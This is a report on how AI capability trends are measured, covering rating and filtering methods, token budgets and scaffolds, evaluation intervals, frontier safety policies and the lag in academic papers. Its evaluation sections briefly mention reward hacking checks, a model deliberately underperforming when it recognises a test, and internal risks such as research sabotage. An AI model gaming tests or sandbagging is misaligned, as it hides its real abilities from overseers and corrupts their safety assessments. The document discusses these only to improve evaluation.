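The constant *b* controls how quickly the trend changes. Once the trend equals the true growth rate, the forecasts are right on average and the lag is zero. In the example with 10-point measurement errors, setting both constants to 0.2 removes the 8-point lag and raises the random error from 3.3 points to 4.4.

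However, Holt's method treats a sudden jump as the start of a trend. With the same constants and no measurement error, its estimate after a single jump of 100 points reaches 98 on the sixth result and overshoots to 125 by the twelfth. An evaluator who used it after one unusually large advance would overestimate both capability and the pace of progress for a while.

It also lags if growth keeps accelerating. If the growth rate rises by *q* with each result, the estimated level settles (1 − *a*)*q*/(*ab*) below the true value. With both constants at 0.2 and a growth rate that rises by 1 point per result, the estimate settles 20 points too low.

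### Letting the step depend on the uncertainty

A fixed step is too small for a new player and too large for a player whose ability is stable and well known. The Glicko system, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed from Elo, therefore tracks a rating deviation (*RD*) for each player, which measures how uncertain the rating is. For one game against an opponent whose rating is known exactly, the equivalent of *K* is

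*K* = *q* / (1/*RD*² + *q*²*E*(1 − *E*))

Here *q* is ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058. Against an equally rated opponent, *K* is 14 for a rating deviation of 50, 53 for a deviation of 100, and 350 for a deviation of 350. A player with a very uncertain rating can therefore gain or lose 175 points in one game, and some of those changes will be due to luck.

Each game reduces the rating deviation, and time between games increases it again. Glicko works well if ability changes slowly, but Sigfrid and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable for rapid growth, because a player who plays often gets smaller and smaller updates. They left it out of their comparison for this reason, so they didn't measure how large the problem is. If the deviation rose faster between games, updates would stay larger, but the ratings would again be noisier. A later version, Glicko-2, adds a measure of how erratic each player's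 results are.

The Kalman filter is a more general method for tracking something that changes while it is being measured. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, show that Elo and Glicko are both special cases of an approximate version. In its simplest form, the filter moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference between the new result and the forecast:

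gain = *P*/(*P* + *V*)

*P* is the variance of the forecast and *V* is the variance of the measurement error. The gain is close to 1 when the forecast is very uncertain and close to 0 when the measurement is very uncertain.

Suppose capability changes randomly between results, with a variance one twentieth of the measurement variance. If nothing is known at the start, the gain is 1 for the first result, then 0.51, 0.36 and 0.29, and eventually settles at 0.2. From then on, the filter is the same as an exponentially weighted average with *a* = 0.2. If the assumed change is zero, the gain keeps falling towards zero and every result counts equally. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) similarly notes that a game-rating model becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model if skill does not change.

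A Kalman filter with a local linear trend allows both the level and the growth rate to change:

new level = old level + old trend + random change in level

new trend = old trend + random change in trend

result = level + measurement error

The filter forecasts the next result, then corrects the level and the trend in proportion to the forecast error. The assumed sizes of the three random terms determine both proportions. If results arrive at regular intervals and the assumptions stay the same, the proportions settle at constant values, and the filter becomes Holt's method with particular values of *a* and *b*. Unlike Holt's method, the filter gives a margin of error and can adjust for irregular gaps between results or for some results being noisier than others.

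The filter still needs an assumption about how quickly the pace of progress can change, expressed as the variance of the trend. An evaluator who estimated this variance from a period of steady growth would set it too low. The filter would then treat the first signs of an acceleration mostly as measurement error and underestimate the gains, although a run of forecasts that were all too low would reveal the mistake. If the variance were set too high, a few lucky results would look like an acceleration.

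When an evaluator knows that a model has changed, the best remedy is usually to start a new rating for the new version. The new rating has no lag from old votes, and its margin of random error falls from about 22 points after 1,000 decisive votes to about 7 after 10,000. Filters are more useful when changes are gradual or unannounced.

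## Changes in how models are prompted, equipped and run

Ratings and filters can correct for noise and delay, but they can't recover an ability that never appeared in the test runs. Whether it appears depends on elicitation, meaning how the model is prompted, equipped and run, and elicitation methods keep improving. Evaluators who keep the same set-up so that results stay comparable may underestimate newer models that could have used a better one. But if they upgrade the set-up along with the models, they may mistake the effect of better methods for an improvement in the models themselves.

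### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorted them into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolds, selecting among several solutions, and generating data. To compare techniques that helped on different tasks, the researchers expressed each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

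A model's measured performance at release could therefore fall well short of what people would soon achieve with it. But the researchers ran no experiments of their own, and people rarely publish techniques that fail, so a typical new technique probably improves performance less than these figures suggest.

Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested two of these, further training and a second attempt, on a small model, Qwen3-14B, using a set of hacking challenges. The original model solved 2.0% of the challenges with one attempt and 3.0% with two. After further training, it solved 7.7% and 9.6%. The second attempt added almost twice as many percentage points for the trained model, so testing each technique separately would have missed part of their combined effect.

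Changing a single setting can make a large difference to a model's score. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 tasks with low, medium and high reasoning budgets, and counted a task as solved only if the model passed it in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32.3% of the tasks on low and 55.9% on high, with almost all of the gain between medium and high. GPT-5.4 stayed between 57.8% and 61.5% across the three settings. The gap between the models was therefore 27 points on medium but only 4 points on high.

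### How much do larger token budgets help?

Some of the best-controlled measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model ran every task ten times and could submit new answers during a run. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the scaffold replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

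The table compares scores at AISI's limit with scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
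| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, mostly because the budget increased only slightly. HealthBench scores hardly improved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

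These scores may overstate what a user would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers gave no feedback and scored only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Software tests can provide such feedback in real work, but someone with a hard research question usually has no answer key.

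Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 programming and hacking tasks with the time the task takes a skilled person. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and caps the measured time horizon, much as a shortage of long tasks does. Doubling the budget would raise that cap 2 to 2.7 times. No model completed AISI's The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

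An agent that fails after running out of tokens wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined failed attempts on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. One model reached its token limit in about 81% of them and another in 19%, but success on Cybench barely rose for either model as the simulated budget grew. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested other models and found that their success on Cybench did rise with spending. On BOTS v1, which involves investigating security logs, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score and cost less than some lower-scoring runs. Extra spending there often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial evidence.

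A model's capability also includes how well it uses its token budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to build cheap programs that could do a task at scale. Letting them exceed the limit improved some of the poor results but not all. A higher limit would not have helped one agent, which concluded that its workload had 49 items when there were millions, delivered 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

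### Do newer models gain more?

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger budgets of tokens or turns helped both older and newer models, but that newer models improved more and could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to think that modest budgets were enough, because many models stopped making progress early in a run.

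Such budgets are affordable. AISI's average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, that run cost less than two hours of human work would. A set-up at this price seems reasonably available. The total bill still grows quickly, because an evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

The token budget also affected how fast models appeared to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in 80% time horizons on its hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that, with the smaller budget, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold.

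The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. With the larger budget, the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier was about 14 hours, but AISI puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours. The estimate therefore extrapolates beyond the tasks and depends partly on the regularization in the fit. AISI estimated performance at different budgets by counting a run as a failure if it hadn't succeeded within a given number of tokens. Comparing budgets within the same run reduces noise, but an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster, so this method can make small budgets look worse than they are.

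According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that its results stay comparable, although it knows that the limit reduces success. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the horizons cannot be calculated. The limit makes the old tasks harder, so they stay useful for longer. But the resulting horizon only measures what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, and so understates what it can do with more.

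An improvement in set-up can help newer models less than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on all five benchmarks the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split. A ceiling effect may explain part of this pattern, since a model that usually succeeds in one run has little to gain from ten.

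Whether an evaluation understates or overstates progress therefore depends on what the evaluator restricts. A small token budget tends to limit newer models more, which makes progress look slower, while allowing only one attempt limits older models more, which makes it look faster. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so even a real average gain can include losses on some tasks.

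A strict token limit can also favour models that reason briefly over more accurate ones. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with budgets from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. With the largest budget, their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. How well a model coped with tighter limits depended more on how many tokens it normally used than on how accurate it was. If a new generation of models gets better results by reasoning for longer, an evaluation that keeps an old limit will understate the improvement.

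### Separating the model's gain from the set-up's

To find out how much of an improvement comes from the model, an evaluator has to test the old and new models in both the old and new set-ups. Suppose the results on a latent scale are as follows.

| | Old set-up | New set-up | Gain from set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| New model | 110 | 122 | 12 |
| Gain from model | 10 | 18 | |

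The new set-up adds 4 points to the old model and 12 to the new one. The difference, 8 points, is the interaction between model and set-up:

interaction = 122 − 110 − 104 + 100 = 8

If the new set-up is the best one reasonably available, the gain in capability is 18 points. An evaluation with a frozen set-up shows a gain of only 10 because it misses the interaction. The shortfall, in the sense used at the start of the report, has grown from 4 points to 12. If the evaluator instead upgrades the set-up and compares the new result of 122 with the old published 100, the reported gain is 22, which includes 4 points that the old model would also have gained from the new set-up.

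If nobody could have used the new set-up earlier, the 22 points measure how much more people can now do with AI, rather than how much the models themselves have improved. If the new set-up is just a larger budget that anyone could have bought before, the old reading of 100 was already too low, and 22 points overstates both.

The evaluator can't separate these effects without rerunning the old model in the new set-up. The new model scores 122 there. If the old model would have scored 100, the gain is 22. If it would have scored 112, the gain is 10 and there is no interaction. Testing the new model in the old set-up shows that the upgrade adds 12 points to the new model's score, but not how much it would have added to the old model's.

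The systematic shifts that Jo and Wilson describe would cancel in a comparison within one set-up if they were the same for every model. The interaction between model and set-up does not cancel, so testing both models in the same set-up can still give the wrong gain.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. AISI's rough figures for 80% time horizons are a real example, although one row is for a single model and the other is for the whole frontier.

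| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 times |
| Current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |

With the larger budget, the frontier's lead as a ratio rises only from 3 to 3.5, and it doesn't rise at all if the horizon rounded to 2 hours was really 2 hours 20 minutes. The lead grows much more in hours, from 1 hour 20 minutes to 10 hours, but a doubling time depends on ratios. These four numbers are therefore weak evidence about whether the larger budget changes the growth rate. The evidence for that comes from AISI's trend across more models.

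Evaluators can't always rerun old models. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it changed its evaluation software as well as its tasks, and re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running at least a few older models in both set-ups before retiring the old one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range, which also shows whether the gap between generations depends on the budget.

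### How METR chooses and checks a set-up

METR adapts the set-up to each model on the small development set, then runs the main evaluation on a separate, larger set of tasks. Using the same tasks for both would tend to inflate the score, because the set-up that scores best is often partly lucky. If an evaluator tried ten equally good set-ups on 100 tasks each, with a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the best score would average nearly 58%.

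After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a tight limit would make the horizon too short. It also checks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a task marked as passed without doing the intended work, since this would make the horizon too long. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores before METR calculates the horizon.

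*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's own agent software (its scaffolds) is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. If so, METR would miss improvements that those tools give users. METR (2026) tested the claim in February with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Its usual scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts and sees the result, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest.

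METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how often the specialized tool would score higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's explanation is that people mostly use these tools interactively, while its tasks require agents to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond.

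METR also suspected that Opus 4.5 needed more tokens in Claude Code, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimated horizon. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because METR started with a budget more than three times AISI's standard limit and tested a different kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues also found little benefit from larger budgets on SWE-Bench Pro.

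Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If that holds, any single frozen scaffold would put one of them at a disadvantage. Choosing a scaffold for each model gives a better estimate of what that model can do, but improvements in METR's own methods could then add to the trend. The February tests suggest that the choice between these scaffolds added little for those two models, but they don't show how much a scaffold designed for the tasks could add.

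### A margin for methods nobody has tried

Even a careful evaluator will miss some methods that people discover later, so a safety assessment may need to add a margin to the measured level. The margin is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the time period, budget and kinds of improvement it covers. For example, if six months of work on scaffolds had raised the last five models by between 3 and 9 points, an evaluator who measured a level of 110 could add 9 points for another six months of such work. Evaluators would estimate those past gains by rerunning old models in newer set-ups. If newer models gain more from better set-ups than older ones do, as in the two-by-two example, a margin based on older models will be too small.

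The easiest part of the margin to estimate is the effect of a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the token limit:

slope = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 46% with 5 million tokens and 49% with 10 million, the slope is about 10 points for each tenfold increase. Extending that line gives a rough estimate of the score with a larger budget, but the curve may soon flatten. The researchers consider a score nearly level when the slope is less than 1 point. On TerminalBench and AISI's hacking tasks, every model's slope was still above 1 point at the token limit. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in simulated cyberattacks, so its score there was a lower bound.

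AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It also wants to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Even when a larger budget would no longer raise the score, a different tool or scaffold could.

Evaluators rely more on judgement for new methods. In its scaffold post, METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 built for coding, would have more than twice GPT-5's time horizon in Codex, but it hadn't tested this. According to METR's summary of a survey in Claude Mythos Preview's documentation, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. The survey directly shows what respondents expect from better elicitation, but METR warns that such opinions are hard to quantify.

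METR also sets margins in terms of future models. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating beyond human control. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be an incremental improvement, with a time horizon of 162 minutes and an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. This margin allows for better models and better elicitation together, but only if progress stays incremental.

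These methods also assume that the model tries to succeed, but a model that can tell a test from real use could deliberately underperform and hide a dangerous capability.

Adding margins to a trend requires more care than adding one to a single result. A larger margin for newer models makes progress look faster, and evaluators can tell whether that extra growth is real only by rerunning older models.

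## The delay between a model's arrival and its published result

Better elicitation brings measured capability closer to what a model can do on the day of the test. But even a perfect measurement of the frontier is too low once a better model exists. The gap depends on how old the measurement is and how fast models are improving.

### What a six-month interval costs

If the frontier's time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, the current horizon exceeds the last reading by a factor of

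2^(delay / doubling time)

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, if an evaluator measured the frontier every six months, the latest published figure would be too low by a factor of about 1.8 after three months and about 3.2 just before the next measurement. If the published horizon were 10 hours, the true one would by then be about 32 hours.

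| Age of the reading | 7-month doubling | 4.3-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10.1 |

The first two doubling times come from METR's 2025 paper and from version 1.1 of its task suite, for models released since 2023. On the ECI, steady progress is a straight line, so the shortfall is the growth rate multiplied by the delay. At 13 points a year, a six-month-old reading is 6.5 points too low.

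The formula uses only the doubling time, which is better known than the horizons. A 10% error in a 3.6-month doubling time would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6, and the doubling times in ErnestScribbler's reanalyses changed by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters more. For models released since 2024, METR's change of task suite alone raises the factor from 3.2 to 4.1.

The delay is measured from the test date, so it includes the time spent on analysis and publication. If results take half a month to come out, an evaluator would have to start a new test every 3.1 months to keep the published figure within a factor of two of the frontier. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the interval would have to shrink to 1.3 months, and the half-month of processing would take up more than a quarter of the permitted delay.

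### Jumps between readings

The formula assumes smooth growth, but the frontier of released models moves only when a company releases a better one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the longest measured horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. Smooth growth with a 3.6-month doubling time would have raised it to about 8. If an evaluator who measures every six months had taken a reading the week before the release, that reading would have been too low by a factor of 2.4 within days, and by at least that much for almost six months. The 12-hour estimate has a wide interval, so the size of this jump is uncertain, but a smaller jump would cause the same kind of error.

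Multiplying the old reading by the formula's factor doesn't solve the problem, because the result is too high if no better model has appeared and can be too low after a jump. Forecasts from past trends have the same weakness. In January 2026, the post's author gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

If a model's capabilities jump at a random time, tests run every six months will detect the jump three months later on average. Testing more often shortens the delay but adds tests when nothing has changed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in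 real time and building systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends.

### What should set off a new evaluation?

An evaluator can tie the next test to an event instead of a date, such as training compute growing by a set factor. A developer knows how much compute it is using before training ends, so this trigger is hard to miss. But models also improve for other reasons. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A trigger based on compute alone would have prompted tests at the same rate as before, even though progress had roughly doubled in speed.

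Early safety policies therefore used effective compute, which also accounts for more efficient algorithms. But the developer has to estimate the efficiency gain, and an estimate based on saturated benchmarks could be too low.

A second option is to run cheap tests often and start a full evaluation when a score crosses an alert level. The alert level has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for progress between tests and during the full evaluation. If capability rises by 13 ECI points a year, the cheap test runs every three months and the full evaluation takes two weeks, the margin has to be at least 3.8 points. If progress doubles in speed, the margin has to double too, and a large jump could exceed either margin. Errors in the cheap test can also prevent an alert. For example, scores on a benchmark near its ceiling may never reach the alert level.

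A third option is to test a model before a company's own staff start using it. This earlier test matters most for risks that arise inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research or speeding up the development of its successors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has followed such a rule. The company also has to decide what counts as use, since researchers try out unfinished versions throughout development.

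Retesting on a regular schedule would still catch some improvements that these triggers miss, because people can find a better scaffold or prompting method for an existing model without a new training run or release.

### Rules in company policies and the EU code

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set an evaluation frequency, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first policies of these three companies tied evaluations to increases in effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for an evaluation at every twofold increase, Anthropic's 2023 policy called for one at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed for one at every sixfold increase.

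An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) helps convert these multiples into time. In the example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year because compute and algorithms each contribute a threefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress then means 81-fold growth in a year.

| First policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Interval at normal pace | Interval at double pace |
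|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

These intervals shorten automatically when progress speeds up, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and similar work. In this example, the three-month rule would have triggered testing first for both companies, even if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic lengthened its limit to six months in October 2024.

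In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports on the capabilities, threats and safeguards of its models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these appear every three to six months. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a report's capability measurements would be too low by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 by the time the next report replaced it.

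Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, doesn't list the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify them in advance, and relies on analysis and arguments instead. It will consider the threshold for automating AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

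If a company waits for observations, it will be slow to notice that it has reached a threshold based on the rate of progress, because measuring a new rate takes results from several models. The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act sooner. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR then concluded that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it.

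If Cotra is right, the August report missed an acceleration that had started ten months earlier. But METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be below the threshold of two. The timing matters because Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reaches that threshold.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, although it can make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it checks after each post-training run whether capabilities have changed materially. It repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

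Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should warn it when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. It can test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing safety margin. This addresses the problem of a fixed interval, but the company decides when the margin is no longer adequate. The April 2026 update added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, which let the company apply safeguards earlier.

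A new model that only Google's staff use wouldn't trigger the assessment that precedes external release. The framework does cover some internal risks, however. If a model reaches the critical level for machine-learning research, Google DeepMind has to show that the risk is acceptable before any high-risk internal use. The company may also use how much AI is speeding up its own work to judge how close its models are to that level.

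OpenAI moved away from a fixed compute multiple in its April 2025 framework. The framework covers new frontier models intended for release and updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI uses them only internally.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they define in advance, which can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt from this update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more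 capable one will reach the market within a month.

The factor of 3.2 applies when policymakers treat a six-monthly report as a description of the frontier. It doesn't apply to the report's results for a model that stays the same, which become less accurate only as people find better ways to use the model.

### How long evaluators take

METR's estimate of at least one to two weeks per model covers more than running the tasks. The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. To test an unreleased model, METR also has to set up access controls and learn how a new interface behaves. For an open-weight model, it needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since many of the tasks are private.

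The actual delay varies much more than this estimate suggests. The table compares some models' public release dates with METR's log of additions to its chart.

| Model | Released | Added to the chart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
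| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, so the result could appear on the same day. The two longest delays overlap with METR's move to a new task suite in January, so they may not be typical. The chart's estimate of the frontier also lagged by less than the longest delays, because results for other strong models appeared in the meantime.

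Some models never get a result. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI. After its May update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Skipping models can make an estimate of frontier capability too low but not too high, because the best tested model can't be better than the best existing model.

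The largest delay was the 196-day gap in METR's chart while METR lacked long tasks. If the frontier doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.5 over that period.

### Models already in use

Counting from a model's release date understates the delay if the company was already using the model internally. METR's study of Anthropic covered three recent unreleased models. One finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Staff were already using them when METR published its report on 5 November, and including them slightly raised METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. By then, the public had waited three to four months for any outside account of the July model. A measure that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.2 in that time.

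In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates are subjective, but they suggest that an evaluation of the best public model would have poorly reflected the capabilities of the tools staff were using.

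Outside evaluators can see these models only if the company lets them, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which also reports that critics question whether METR can serve as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Continuous access could shorten the delay considerably. A one-off study like METR's takes 11 weeks, long enough for the frontier to grow by a factor of 1.6.

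### Older models in academic papers

Academic researchers take longer than specialist evaluators to publish results on a new model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the models tested in academic research are behind the frontier. A search for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 found 112,303 candidate records, and the study included 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. An AI model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text where available.

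For each paper, the researchers compared the tested model with the highest ECI to the best model publicly available at the time of the test. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, or nearly ten months of progress at 13 points a year. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

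When the gap grows, published results understate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. If the frontier rose by 13 points a year, the best models in these papers improved by only about 9. A reader who relied on these papers would therefore underestimate the gains by roughly 30%.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text stated when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

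This difference has two likely explanations. If researchers typically ran their tests more than 180 days before publication, the study's assumed test dates are too late, and it compared their models with a frontier that didn't exist yet. The assumed dates would have to be about six months too late to explain the whole difference. Researchers who document their tests carefully may also choose newer models. An earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals found that about half gave a test date, which suggests that the papers with dates aren't a representative sample. The figure of 3.52 is better measured, but it may not describe the rest of the literature.

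Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The main analysis treated any model identified only as "ChatGPT" as a version of GPT-3.5, although the product later used stronger models. Choosing the likely model from the date instead reduced the median gap to 9.01 points. The original assumption could also exaggerate the gap's growth, because the product kept improving while the assumed model stayed the same.

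Neither median includes the time from testing to publication. At 13 points a year, another 180 days adds about 6 points, so a paper with a 10-point gap at testing would be about 16 points behind when it came out. Slow research explains only part of the gap at testing, because some researchers tested a smaller or cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that cost and access may play a part, but their data can't establish why researchers chose the models they did.

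Papers often leave out the settings too. Among those that tested models capable of step-by-step reasoning, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. When a paper omits this, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts also drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. The researchers propose a 13-item checklist for reporting these details, and want research funders to pay for access to current models.

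Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a correct finding about an old model remains correct for that model, and that a newer one might fail in the same way. They didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but the result did not meet the standard for confirmation they had set in advance.

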